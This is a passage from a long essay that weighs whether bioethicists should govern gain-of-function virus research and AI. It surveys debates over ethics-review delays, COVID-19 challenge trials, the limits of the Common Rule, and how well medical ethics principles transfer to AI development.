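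Supporters of tighter limits can respond that causing a pandemic is worse than failing to prevent one, much as Beauchamp and Childress treat the duty not to injure as stricter than the duty to help. That claim is plausible but disputed, and bioethicists have no settled theory to support it. According to *Does benefit justify research with children?*, work in moral theory has focused heavily on harming people and little on imposing a risk of harm on them. This gap is a good reason to fund research on the question, but a weaker reason to give bioethicists authority now.

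### Who should judge the research

In September 2023 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for comments on new rules for dangerous pathogen research. Anyone could respond, but the office said it particularly wanted to hear from the institutions and researchers that the rules would cover, and from scientific and professional organisations. Eyal and colleagues objected that the office seemed most interested in hearing from the people with the most money at stake in continuing the research. Some virologists who worry about regulation depend on grants that the rules would control.

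Eyal and colleagues want more people from outside virology and outside the United States to take part, for two main reasons. The first is the democratic principle that everyone should have a say in decisions that affect them. The second is that a virologist may know exactly how a mutation changes a virus but have no special insight into terrorism, statistics or how a health service in Dar es Salaam would cope with an epidemic.

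They also appeal to virologists' self-interest. Only a few laboratories do the dangerous work, so most microbiologists gain nothing from weak oversight but share the public suspicion it causes. They wrote that public trust was already so low that politicians could win votes by suppressing all gain-of-function research, including harmless work. Trump, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *Governing biotechnology to provide safety and security*, make a related point about genetically modified crops, which met a huge backlash in the 1990s after companies and governments failed to engage the public. They want developers to address ethical and social concerns early so that people will accept the products. This gives companies a reason to hire ethicists, but a company that hires one to win acceptance may not want to be told to stop developing a product.

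The argument about conflicts of interest supports involving outsiders in general, not bioethicists in particular. Eyal and colleagues list "population-level bioethics" as a useful discipline alongside decision science, statistics and biosecurity strategy. An epidemiologist from Bangladesh would bring a perspective from outside both virology and the United States, which an American bioethicist could not. Bioethicists can also have awkward ties. Resnik may be entirely fair-minded, as may a virologist, but he works for an institute of NIH, which paid for the H5N1 experiments.

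Researchers can fairly reply that they are already not the only judges of their experiments. *What next for gain-of-function research in Europe?* says that scientists who propose such a study must justify it to their peers, institutions, funders, ethics committees and national authorities. A scientist's university may want the grant as much as the scientist does, but a national authority has less reason to. This review does not fully answer Eyal and colleagues, though, because they are asking who should write the rules that these bodies apply.

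AI companies have begun to face a similar complaint. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, claims that many AI developers lean towards utilitarianism, the view that the goal is to maximise total wellbeing, and that their beliefs are far from representative of the wider population. If that is right, bringing in more professional ethicists would make little sense unless their views were closer to the public's.

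### Practice with moral disagreement

Only the last argument is specific to bioethics. Bioethicists have spent decades helping people who disagree about morality agree on rules. The usual example is the Belmont commissioners, who found it easier to agree on recommendations than on the reasons for them. A government facing a bitter dispute over viruses or AI might want people with that experience.

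Selgelid's paper for NIH shows what such work looks like. He proposes judging each gain-of-function study on eight points:

- how important the question is
- whether the expected benefits outweigh the risks
- whether a safer study would do as well
- how manageable the risks are
- who bears the risks and who benefits
- whether the decision reflects the public's values
- how good the evidence is
- whether other countries accept the work

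A study does better or worse on each of these rather than passing or failing, and a strong result on one point can make up for a weak result on another. Selgelid prefers this to fixed conditions because nobody could say exactly how important a question must be to justify a given danger. Studies in the middle are the most likely to need advice, but he admits that his framework gives clear advice only about studies at the extremes and leaves officials to use their judgement on the rest.

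Nir Eyal, the 2024 commentary's lead author, made a broader case in a 2025 post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, *The Increasing Global Biosecurity Threat*. He thinks philosophers can help with values, probabilities and processes. On values, he argues that scientific knowledge can be compared with human lives, since intuitively no gain in knowledge would be worth a series of terrible pandemics. On probabilities, he points out that much of the research aims to prevent pandemics, so the useful questions are whether a study is more likely to cause a pandemic or prevent one, and whether a safer study could produce the same findings. On processes, he asks when a government may censor results, or a laboratory may turn away an employee who seems dangerous, without treating people unfairly.

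Eyal also raises a problem for his own position. Public debate about biosecurity can show attackers which pathogens and scenarios experts fear most, which makes it harder to follow bioethicists' common advice to be open and consult widely. Resnik answers that officials can usually describe the type of study without revealing sensitive details. This seems workable when residents are discussing a new laboratory, but less so when the danger lies in the idea for the experiment, because describing the type of study may reveal the idea.

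The claim that bioethicists have special experience also has a weakness. Selgelid wrote in 2016 that bioethicists had been slow to join the debate on dual-use research, and that people from other fields had written most of the literature on gain-of-function research. Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and his co-authors applied the rules about risks and benefits in the Nuremberg Code and the Belmont Report to pandemic viruses. One co-author, Evans, was a philosopher, but the episode still suggests that scientists can use the ideas of bioethics without waiting for the profession to take an interest. Eyal also calls philosophical work on these questions rare. He means this as a reason to do more of it, and he discloses related funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker. An official looking for experienced advisers could also take it as a sign that there are few.

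The closest counterpart on AI is *AI Ethics 2.0*, a July 2026 editorial by Liao and Blumenthal-Barby in the American Journal of Bioethics. They argue that the most advanced AI systems need continuing oversight because they change after a hospital approves them, act with less supervision and affect one another. They want every hospital to have a standing body with ethicists, clinicians and technical experts that can suspend or withdraw an AI system. They say only 18 per cent of US health systems have an organisation-wide AI governance strategy. Like Eyal, they think the existing rules lag behind the technology and that bioethicists can help write better ones.

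Liao and Blumenthal-Barby's subject is much narrower than Eyal's, however. They worry about doctors who defer to bad software and about harms that build up slowly over thousands of patients, while Eyal worries about engineered pandemics that could kill more people than the world wars did. Philosophers outside bioethics have come closer to Eyal's subject. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) discusses an article by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne that starts by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then considers how humanity might survive.

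Liao, who directs New York University's Center for Bioethics, has also worked on AI outside hospitals. The centre co-hosted a summit on governing advanced AI in February 2026, and he moderated its public panel, "Who Should Decide AI's Future?". NYU School of Global Public Health's *Governance is a Grind* (2026) lists the speakers, including a philosopher, a constitutional lawyer, the head of an advocacy group and a policy lead from Google DeepMind. Liao's job as moderator was to get people with different expertise and interests to answer the same questions, which is close to what supporters say bioethics does best, although the summit had no power to make any of them act on the answers.

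## The objection that ethics review slows life-saving research

Ethics review boards can stop studies, and many critics of bioethics believe that boards do so too readily and that patients die as a result.

Critics of ethics review start from what happens to a review board after each kind of mistake. If it approves a trial and a volunteer dies, reporters call, the family may sue and federal officials may suspend other research at the university. If it holds up a trial of a good drug for six months, the patients who die in the meantime never learn that the drug could have saved them. If the drug would save 10,000 lives a year, the delay leads to 5,000 deaths, more than any one trial is likely to cause, and nobody blames the board. Even conscientious members can therefore learn to delay trials by asking for one more change to the consent form.

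A board can't know in advance which drugs will work, and most experimental drugs fail. If one in ten works, the six-month delay leads to 500 deaths on average instead of 5,000. Those deaths are still hard to justify unless the review prevents harm on a similar scale. The estimate is also too high if the review adds less than six months, which may happen when the researchers are waiting for other things at the same time.

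### Pinker, Whitney and other critics

In August 2015 the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, in *The moral imperative for bioethics*, told the field to "get out of the way". He noted that the world lost an estimated 2.5 billion years of life to early death and disability from disease in 2010, and argued that even a one-year delay to an effective treatment could mean death or disability for millions of people. He objected to holding up research in the name of "dignity" or "social justice", which he considered too vague, and to scaring people with harms in the distant future. He pointed out that people predict technology badly and that earlier critics had condemned vaccination, anaesthesia and in-vitro fertilisation. He thought medicine advances slowly enough for doctors to deal with foreseeable harms as they arise.

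Pinker accepted that researchers must protect individuals from identifiable harm, but he thought existing safeguards were already ample. He did not call for abolishing review boards. Fernandez Lynch (2015), herself a bioethicist, read him in *Pinker on the “moral imperative” for bioethics* as warning against overprotection in all of science, and agreed with much of what he said. She suggested welcoming new advances unless there was strong reason to worry. The Incidental Economist's *Steven Pinker is right about biotech and wrong about bioethics* argued that Pinker was making a bioethical argument himself, and a poor one. The Conversation's *Locking horns over bioethics* found him largely correct but agreed that he relied on moral assumptions of his own.

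Pinker's advice to deal with harms as they arise suits a drug that injures a few patients before doctors notice, but it is much less suited to a virus that could spread around the world.

Simon Whitney, a physician and ethicist at Baylor College of Medicine, argues in his 2023 book *From Oversight to Overkill* that the review system became much more rigid in the late 1990s, when federal officials suspended research at several leading institutions, and universities began to run their review boards to avoid penalties. In 2011 he and the law professor Carl Schneider proposed a method for estimating the number of lives lost because of review, similar to the sum above.

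Whitney's book was read by people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and by writers who campaign for faster scientific progress. In a review of the book, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander guessed that boards save a handful of people a year while their delays kill between 10,000 and 100,000. His range is wide because no one has collected the data that would narrow it. Alec Stapp, who co-founded a think tank for the progress movement, called bioethicists grifters and said that early in the COVID-19 pandemic they had stopped challenge trials.

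### How long review takes

The two sides cite very different delays, partly because they measure from different starting points. In a 2026 exchange, Tsan, who defends ethics review boards, claimed there was no evidence that they delay clinical trials. The reply, *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”*, cited a median of 216 days between the first planning call and approval by a central board, and 784 days between the first application to a regulator and the opening of a stroke trial at a hospital. These waits are long, but the first includes time researchers spent preparing their application, and the second probably includes time spent on contracts and other permissions.

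Other studies come closer to measuring how long review boards take. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval in the Implementation of an Improvement*, followed one study of hospital quality improvement through 14 boards. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* compared how 35 boards responded to two protocols that another board had already approved. *Challenges in institutional ethical review process and approval* reports typical approval times at hospitals approached for an international study in lower- and middle-income countries.

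| Source | What the clock measured | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | Submission to approval | 14 days (mean) |
| Patel and colleagues | Researchers preparing the submission | 45 days (mean) |
| *Challenges in institutional ethical review process and approval* | Typical ethics approval | 35 days (median) |
| *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* | Time to final decision | 38.5 days (median), range 0 to 139 |
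| *Responses to Commentaries* | First planning call to central approval | 216 days (median) |
| *Responses to Commentaries* | First regulatory application to opening a trial site | 784 days (median) |

A typical board seems to take two to six weeks, though some are much slower. That is less than the critics' rhetoric suggests, but the second row of the table partly supports them. The researchers in that study took three times as long to submit their applications as the boards took to answer them, and Patel and colleagues suspect that unclear definitions and differing readings of the regulations caused this. If so, a board's own records leave out much of the delay it causes. They also leave out an unknown number of studies that scientists never proposed because the paperwork looked hopeless.

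Shortening the review would not always start a trial sooner. If the contract takes three months, a board that decides in two weeks instead of six may make no difference. *Systems approach to assessing and improving local human research Institutional Review Board* (Fontanesi, Magit et al., 2018) analysed more than 8,000 applications for ethics approval, contracts and Medicare coverage analysis, a check on which costs the public insurer will pay. Staffing, the source of funding and the number of extra reviews all affected how long researchers waited. Board directors also regard slow approval as a problem. *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards* (Caligiuri, Allen et al., 2017) examined 807 clinical trials at five University of California campuses to find out what delayed them.

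There is less evidence on the financial cost of review. In *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, Silberman and Kahn (2011) looked for proof that boards burden research and found a burden likely only for studies that several local boards had to review. They also found that no national system collected evidence on how review affects research. Any figure for the total financial cost of American ethics review, or for the total lives lost because of it, is therefore an extrapolation from a few studies.

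### One study, many boards

When several boards review the same study, they often disagree. Of the 14 boards that Patel and colleagues followed, 12 used a faster procedure meant for low-risk research, and two sent the study to a full meeting. Eleven sites had to document consent and three did not. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* describes an earlier study of cystic fibrosis genetics that went to 31 American boards. Twenty-four gave it a full review, while seven judged the risk minimal and expedited it.

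Applied Clinical Trials' *Frustration with IRB Bureaucracy & Despotism* (2011) describes how a dozen boards reviewed a general brochure on the risks and benefits of joining a trial. All of them wanted changes, and one rejected it on the absurd ground that educational material should not include the word "hope". This is a single anecdote from an angry critic, but the two studies show the same inconsistency in less striking cases.

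Local differences explain some of this, since one hospital may have sicker patients than another. But they hardly explain why seven boards judged the same genetic study to pose minimal risk while 24 judged it riskier. The incentive argument implies that boards will be too strict, but these results suggest that they are also erratic. An erratic board could delay a harmless study and then approve a dangerous one, so simply making every board more lenient would not solve the problem.

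The main reform has been to let one board review a study for all its sites. The National Cancer Institute set up a central board in 2001, and NIH did the same in 2013 for StrokeNet, a network with 27 regional centres. According to *Ten years of Central IRB review for an NIH-funded large clinical trial*, NIH began to require single review for studies at several sites in 2018, the health department followed in 2020, and the FDA proposed a similar rule in 2022. Supporters had reasons besides saving time, and *The IRB Reliance Exchange (IREx)* cites findings that duplicate reviews take a large share of some grants and may make studies less likely to meet ethical standards.

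Single review seems to help most after the first approval. *Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials* describes a trial in which the first hospital waited 11 months for approval under single review, while later hospitals waited about one month each. The article also cites an analysis of industry trials in which shared boards took a fifth as long as local boards. But one slow board can now delay every site, and many universities still do their own shorter local review.

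Single-board review also creates paperwork, because each hospital has to sign an agreement to rely on an outside board. Johnson, Singleton and colleagues (2022), in *Key lessons and strategies for implementing single IRB review*, report that their network supported more than 70 studies through over 800 such arrangements, or about 11 per study. They advise separating the single board's job from the other duties of each hospital's research office so that the two do not duplicate work.

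### Whether boards protect volunteers

Delay might be justified if boards prevented enough harm, but nobody has measured how much they prevent. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), an audit by the agency that investigates federal programmes for Congress, found that the two agencies that oversee American boards had never assessed how well reviews protect people. Official bodies had been recommending such an assessment since 1998.

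Academic research has not filled the gap in evidence on whether ethics review works. *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) gathered the existing studies of American boards. Grady later said, in CenterWatch's *NIH official sees need to evaluate effectiveness of IRBs in protecting study*, that none of the 45 studies had tried to measure effectiveness. A wider search, *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls and colleagues, 2015), found 198 papers on ethics review. Three-quarters assessed administration, and only seven studied the research participants whom the boards are supposed to protect.

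It is hard to measure how well a review board protects participants, because a study's sponsor, doctors and nurses also watch for danger, and a trial might have had no injuries even without the board's review. The government considered a central database of participants' medical problems, which would have allowed comparisons between boards, but dropped the idea after many people doubted that the figures would be informative. GAO lists cheaper alternatives, such as sending boards mock protocols with ethical problems to see whether they notice them, or asking participants whether they felt protected. Few researchers have studied these methods.

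GAO tried something like a mock protocol in 2009. Its investigators invented a medical device and submitted a fake study of it to three independent boards, which are not part of any university or hospital. One board approved it. The investigators also registered a fictitious board with the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the health department's oversight office. Three boards are too few to give a failure rate, but the test shows that some boards are too lenient, the opposite of the problem critics describe.

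Independent boards also weaken the incentive argument. Private-equity firms own some of them, and the boards earn more when they review more studies, so they have a reason to please the companies that send them work. Independent boards' share of the research on certain experimental drugs rose from 25 per cent in 2012 to 48 per cent in 2021, and the single-review rule may raise it further. The senators who requested the audit feared lax review much more than slow review. The Office of Senator Warren (2023) said that private-equity takeovers had worsened conflicts of interest and gaps in oversight.

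Federal inspectors could catch bad boards, but they visit very few. OHRP and the FDA together oversee roughly 2,300 boards. OHRP, which had three or four people working on compliance, averaged seven inspections a year between 2010 and 2021. Its officials said that recent routine inspections had found no major systemic problems, but GAO replied that this might only reflect how few inspections there were. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year and has since calculated that visiting every board once in five years would take over 300 a year.

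GAO now counts its recommendation on effectiveness as implemented, because the health department met with experts in 2023 and 2024 to discuss how to measure it. GAO notes that the department has not adopted any new measure. In December 2025 the department said that staff cuts were slowing its work on inspections.

Neither critics nor defenders can show whether boards do more harm than good. Emily Largent told Pierson and Gibert that the rules tend to work as a "one-way ratchet", since each scandal leads to protections that nobody later removes. But she would not say that the whole system is too protective, because no one knows how many people would get hurt if the government loosened it. Govind Persad was more confident that letting researchers or transplant surgeons regulate themselves would be "a lot worse". The Tuskegee study gives him some support because it shows what doctors did without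 effective outside review, but it is little evidence of whether today's boards need to ask for so much.

### The dispute over COVID-19 challenge trials

Critics most often cite the human challenge trial. An ordinary vaccine trial needs thousands of people, because researchers have to wait for enough of them to catch the disease. In a challenge trial, researchers expose every volunteer to the virus, so they can get an answer from a hundred or so people within weeks. In March 2020 Nir Eyal, Marc Lipsitch and the epidemiologist Peter Smith proposed testing COVID-19 vaccines this way. They wanted to use young, healthy volunteers, isolate them and give them excellent medical care.

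The proposal was risky because doctors had no reliable treatment for volunteers who became seriously ill, and no one knew the long-term effects of the disease. A vaccine that protected people in their twenties might also work less well in people over 70, who needed it most. But volunteers could understand and accept the risks, as kidney donors accept the risks of surgery, and a faster vaccine might save a very large number of lives.

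In July 2020 the advocacy group 1Day Sooner, which represents people willing to join such trials, published an open letter to Francis Collins, then director of NIH. The signatories asked the US government and its allies to begin preparing immediately by producing the virus safely and finding places to isolate volunteers. They included the utilitarian Peter Singer and Christine Korsgaard, one of the best-known living Kantians. Thomas Scanlon, Jeff McMahan, Shelly Kagan, Larry Temkin, Johann Frick, Jeff Sebo and Julian Savulescu also signed, as did the bioethicists Arthur Caplan and Eyal. Utilitarians and Kantians disagree about a great deal, so their agreement here is some evidence that the trials were defensible. It is weaker evidence of what the average bioethicist thought, because people who disagreed with the letter did not sign it.

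Britain ran the first COVID-19 challenge trial. The government announced funding in October 2020, an ethics committee approved the study in February 2021, and a team led by Imperial College London infected the first volunteers in March, three months after Britain began vaccinating the public. The researchers put a small dose of virus into the noses of 36 people aged 18 to 29, but did not test a vaccine. Of the 34 volunteers analysed, 18 became infected. None became seriously ill, though most of those infected temporarily lost some of their sense of smell. Virus appeared in the throat within about two days and peaked about five days after exposure, and rapid home tests were good at detecting people who were probably infectious.

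The British timetable gives a rough idea of how soon earlier challenge trials could have produced results. Britain took about five months to get from the funding announcement to the first infection. A government that announced funding in April 2020 and worked at the same pace would have infected its first volunteers in September. Researchers would then have needed to find a dose that infected people reliably, vaccinate a new group, wait several weeks for immunity to develop and expose the group to the virus. They might have known in November whether the vaccine worked. Pfizer announced on 9 November 2020 that its vaccine worked, after an ordinary trial with about 44,000 participants that had started in late July.

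On these assumptions, challenge trials would have sped up the first vaccines little, if at all. A much faster effort might have gained a month or two, but regulators would still have wanted safety data from thousands of people, and factories could make only a limited number of doses. Even a few weeks could have mattered, since more than 10,000 people a day were dying of COVID-19 in January 2021. Challenge trials might also have helped more with later vaccines, or with comparing several candidates. The estimated gain would be larger if a government had built the isolation units and trained the staff before the pandemic began, which is probably the best lesson supporters can draw from the episode.

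It is also unclear whether ethics review was the obstacle. The signatories asked a government to make the virus and provide the buildings, which no review board could have done. A board rules on a study after someone submits it, and the British committee approved the one it received.

### Whether bioethicists are to blame

Devin Kalish, a master's student in bioethics and an effective altruist, defended the field against criticism from other effective altruists. Kalish argued that the critics were blaming bioethicists for decisions made by research ethics boards and compliance offices, and compared this to blaming political philosophers for gridlock in Congress. The boards and offices are cautious because they fear lawsuits and the regulations are vague. Kalish expected that if every bioethicist vanished, the boards would carry on with lawyers and doctors.

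Kalish also asked about ten people on the course, including two professors, whether they supported the 1Day Sooner letter. One opposed it, one declined to answer and the rest supported it. Such a small sample is very weak evidence, but critics had offered mostly newspaper quotations. Kalish suspected that reporters call a bioethicist when they want someone to object to a popular medical idea, and that readers then assume the whole field shares the objection.

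One critic who had written at length about review boards agreed that he should have complained about "institutionalized research ethics" and not about bioethicists. The journalist Tom Chivers, who had asked in a headline how many lives bioethics had cost, wrote in the same article that bioethicists might not be the problem. Largent similarly told Pierson and Gibert that ethicists make recommendations but regulators and institutions decide what becomes policy, so holding ethicists solely responsible for every protective rule gives them "far too much credit".

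Other critics answered that the profession had done little to oppose the boards' worst decisions. They argued that bioethics works almost entirely as a veto, since ethicists can stop a study but can rarely get one started. They added that hospitals and universities justify their rules by citing a consensus among bioethicists that may not exist, and that bioethicists seldom correct them in public. A critic who had worked in the field thought Kalish had counted the wrong people. The ethicists who signed the letter were mostly philosophers, whereas the main American professional society has many doctors, nurses and social workers, who have closer ties to hospitals. Kalish accepted that the evidence over-represented philosophers.

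A later survey of 824 American academic bioethicists, by Pierson, Gibert and their colleagues, strengthens this rejoinder. In it, 71 per cent considered the protections that review boards provide appropriate, 15 per cent wanted more protection and only 14 per cent thought there was too much. The profession's silence therefore seems to reflect general satisfaction with the system more than timidity. Persad was not surprised, since many of the respondents work within the review system and were unlikely to call it a disaster. Their satisfaction does not show that the boards work, because bioethicists have no more data on that than their critics do.

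Persad thinks money also shapes what bioethicists criticise. Funders pay for research on the ethics of new technology, such as genomics, and conference organisers often schedule an ethicist last to raise doubts about the science just presented. Few people pay for a session on the harm of leaving things as they are. Persad would like to see more work like that of the bioethicist Michelle Meyer, who, as he recalls, has said that it is sometimes unethical not to do a study. Largent has argued in her research that the United States is far too cautious about paying trial participants.

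Kalish thought the strongest version of the criticism was that bioethicists are among the few people who could press the boards to change, but most have other priorities. After the survey came out, Kalish agreed with the critics slightly more.

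## The objection that bioethics is the wrong tool

An American review board usually has no power over an experiment that makes a virus more dangerous, or over the training of a large AI model, because neither necessarily counts as research on human subjects. Critics who blame ethics review for delaying such work assume that it does have this power. Some opponents conclude from the boards' limited power that bioethics has the wrong scope for these dangers. Others say that its principles work only in medicine, or that ethics committees know too little about security. More hostile critics say that ethics bodies mainly make other people's decisions look respectable.

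### What a review board may look at

The Common Rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), determines when an IRB must review a project. Exemptions aside, review is required if a federal agency that has adopted the rule conducts, supports or regulates the project, and the project is research (a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge) that involves a human subject. HHS's *Human Subject Regulations Decision Charts* (2020) presents this test as flow charts for researchers who are unsure.

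A human subject is a living individual whose information or biological samples a researcher obtains through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information or samples the researcher uses. The wording has changed little in decades. The National Academies' *Tracing Changes in Regulatory Language* dates the "living individual" definition to 1981 and shows that the agencies kept it in 1991.

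Suppose a laboratory with an NIH grant wants to make H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between ferrets. The work is federally funded research, but an IRB would have nothing to review because the work has no human subjects. An accident could still endanger far more people than a drug trial could. The technicians might catch the virus, but the researchers are not studying them. Testing the technicians' blood for signs of infection would not normally make them subjects, because the laboratory does it to check their exposure and not to produce general knowledge. The researchers never deal with the neighbours. The virus may have come from a patient, but the sample does not count if the patient has died or if the researchers cannot readily identify them. When scientists rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus with the help of tissue from people it had killed, those people were not human subjects either.

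If a company trains a large AI model with its own money, for a use that no agency covered by the rule regulates, the answer to the first question is no, and the test ends there. If a university trained the model with a federal grant and published what it learned, the first two answers would be yes. The model would learn from text by millions of living people, but most of it would come from public websites, where writers can hardly expect privacy. Using emails or medical records with names attached could make their owners human subjects. If the university paid people to compare the model's answers, it would be interacting with them, but the information it collected would arguably be about the answers, not the people. An experiment on whether the model could change participants' political opinions would collect information about the participants, and a board would probably have to review it.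 The board would consider the experiment's risks to them, but not what a terrorist could do with the finished model.

Even when a board has jurisdiction, a clause in the Common Rule limits what it may weigh. Section 46.111(a)(2) requires the board to decide whether the risks to subjects are reasonable given the benefits to them and the importance of the expected knowledge. It also says the board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" as risks within its responsibility. If a challenge trial might reveal which mutations let a flu virus escape a vaccine, the board could count the scientific value of that discovery in the trial's favour, but it could not count the chance that someone would use it to make a weapon as a risk.

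The clause also appears in the Justice Department's version of the rule in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. The University of Nevada, Reno's manual *370. Assessing Reasonableness of Risks in Relation to Benefits* tells boards to leave long-range effects out of the benefits. That is more even-handed than the federal wording, which mentions only risks.

There is a good reason for the clause, since without it a board could block a study of policing because its members disliked the policies that might follow. *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), by SACHRP, a committee that advises the health secretary, defends the clause on the ground that long-range effects are speculative and depend on a chain of other events. Its example is a study of aggression in the younger brothers of teenagers with criminal records. A board should consider that the study might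 directly stigmatise the families, but not that it might lead a government to send such boys to boot camps.

SACHRP also offers a partial reply to the objection about scope. It recommends that boards try to reduce any risk to outsiders that is direct and more than minimal, such as the risk that a volunteer in an infection study will infect a relative. The committee notes that the US government compensated 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had probably caught syphilis from men in the Tuskegee study. It also cites Australian guidance on animal-to-human transplants, which requires ethics committees to consider the potential for catastrophic harm if a transplant passes a disease from an animal to a person.

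SACHRP's advice would not bring the ferret experiment before an IRB, however, because a board considers bystanders only when it is already reviewing a study with human subjects. For biological hazards, SACHRP expects boards to rely on biosafety committees. The head of an agency could still require IRBs to review ferret experiments, since the Common Rule allows the agency to apply some or all of its requirements to other research that it funds or regulates. But this would achieve little on its own, because the boards' criteria are about consent, privacy and the fair selection of subjects, and the experiments have no human subjects.

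The objection is therefore correct about current IRBs, but much weaker against bioethical ideas. The Belmont Report mentions risks to society at large, and most of Selgelid's eight criteria for judging gain-of-function studies can apply to research without human subjects. Regulators chose to exclude long-range effects from IRB review, and they could assign another body to consider them.

### Whether medical ethics transfers to AI

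By 2019 at least 84 public and private initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and many of these resembled the four principles of medical ethics. An expert group set up by the European Commission, for example, chose respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argued that this agreement meant less than it seemed to, because AI development lacked the common aims, professional norms, tested methods and legal accountability that made principles work in medicine.

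Doctors and patients share the aim of making the patient well, and doctors have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. An AI company, by contrast, has a main duty to its shareholders, and it may sell software to an insurer whose interests conflict with those of the people it insures. As of 2026, some AI companies are public benefit corporations, a legal form that lets directors weigh the public good against profit, but their users still cannot demand the loyalty that patients can demand of their doctors.

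Interests conflict less over catastrophic risk than over insurance. An engineer whose AI system escaped human control would be in danger along with everyone else, so developers and the public both want to prevent that. But competing companies may take too much risk, because each would keep most of the profit from being first while the whole world shared the danger.

Medicine also has a long record of working out what good conduct is. The American Medical Association published its first code of ethics in 1847 and has revised it over time, moving from a paternalistic concern with doing good towards more respect for patients' choices. Mittelstadt found the codes of the two largest computing associations, the IEEE and the ACM, short and theoretical by comparison. AI developers come from many disciplines, work in large teams and may never see the people their systems harm, and they still have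 no tradition like medicine's.

Some evidence suggests that codes of ethics alone achieve little. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, 2022) describes an experiment that gave 63 students and 105 professional developers ethical dilemmas about software. The researchers found no evidence that the ACM's code influenced participants' answers. In a separate study of three Finnish health start-ups, interviewees sometimes voiced ethical concerns but had no clear way of acting on them. One described the team's responsibility as keeping the project on schedule. Hypothetical dilemmas and three start-ups are limited evidence. Corrêa and colleagues cite similar results about ethical guidelines in other professions, so the weakness may not be unique to software.

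Mittelstadt argues that AI developers have no tested method for turning a principle into a decision. Suppose a bank wants its lending software to be fair. It could approve the same proportion of men and women, or require the same predicted chance of repayment from everyone, but often it cannot do both. Two banks could sign the same statement about fairness and build software that treats the same applicant differently. In medicine, ethics committees, licensing boards and precedents help settle what a principle requires in a particular case.

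*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposed that companies audit each system against their declared principles before release. Developers have since begun to routinely test their most capable models before release, so this gap is narrower than in 2019. But an auditor given only the word "fairness" still has to decide what it means, and a company that audits itself can choose the meaning that is easiest to satisfy. Medicine's methods are also less proven than Mittelstadt suggests, since nobody has measured how well review boards protect people.

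Legal accountability has changed the most. A doctor who behaves badly can lose their licence, whereas anyone may write software and neither the IEEE nor the ACM can stop them. But in August 2024 the European Union's AI Act came into force, with duties that take effect in stages and fines for companies that break them. Mittelstadt had written that principle-based AI ethics could count as a success if it produced a unified framework with clear duties to users. The Act partly does this, although it does not create a licensed profession from which a regulator could expel a reckless engineer. Yilma (2025), in *From Principles to Process*, describes the European principles that preceded the Act as a "temporary way station" to permanent law, and finds little AI legislation outside Europe.

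The first three differences mostly remain, but legislators have narrowed the fourth in Europe. The history of research ethics suggests that the fourth matters most. American doctors had common aims and a professional code, but these did not prevent the Tuskegee study. Grant conditions and a statute later gave outsiders the power to refuse such a study. Outsiders may likewise be able to hold AI developers to account even if developers do not become much like doctors.

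Corrêa and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They attribute the success of bioethics mainly to legislators turning its debates into law. They report that 98 per cent of the documents in a large review of AI guidelines created no legal obligation, and that fewer than a fifth of the government documents proposed binding rules. In their view, the AI bill that Brazil's Chamber of Deputies approved in September 2021 consisted of principles without the necessary prohibitions and sanctions. They want ethics to become part of developers' training and governments to regulate developers as a profession, so that there is somebody to impose the rules on.

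Pairing ethics with law makes sense, but licensing individuals may be the wrong way to do it. A surgeon often makes a decision personally, but Mittelstadt notes that people can rarely trace a fault in an AI system to one member of the team. Holding the company responsible would avoid that problem. Like AI developers, virologists who alter viruses have no patients, so part of Mittelstadt's argument applies to them too. Germans have long debated whether the virologists' profession can regulate itself.

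### Who can judge a security risk

In 2014 German institutions made competing proposals for overseeing dual-use research. The German Ethics Council, which advises parliament and the government, wanted a law that would define the most worrying research and require scientists to consult a national commission before doing it. Several of its members wanted a federal authority that could approve or refuse experiments. The council also proposed more teaching about biosecurity and a national code of conduct.

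Germany's National Academy of Sciences and its main research funder, the German Research Foundation, preferred self-regulation. They asked research institutions to write their own ethics rules and set up special committees to advise on them. In 2016 they added that existing research ethics committees could do this work. By March 2018 some institutions had set up new committees, others were using their old ones, and some planned no review of their own. The scientists' organisations wanted ethics committees while the national ethics body asked for legislation, nearly the reverse of what someone who blames bioethicists for such committees might expect.

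Salloch (2018), in *The dual use of research ethics committees*, mostly sides with the council. German research ethics committees have at least six members, usually including someone qualified as a judge, an expert in medical ethics and three people with a background in clinical medicine. They can judge whether a drug trial treats its patients properly, but Salloch gives four reasons to doubt that they can judge whether an experiment would help terrorists.

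One objection is that professional ethics mainly governs members of the profession. A university committee can discipline or advise a researcher, but the danger usually comes from an outsider who reads the paper or steals the material. The committee also lacks expertise in terrorism and biological warfare. It has no established link to the security services, which might not want to share secret information with a university. Its scientists have an interest in seeing research go ahead, and they work in a system that rewards them for publishing.

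Salloch also questions the usual practice of teaching the problem as a dilemma between scientific freedom and public safety. Many scientists do not experience it as a dilemma, so the lesson fails to reach them. There are also options between permitting an experiment and banning it, such as doing it but withholding part of the method. And a country that treats each experiment as a separate dilemma may never make a general policy.

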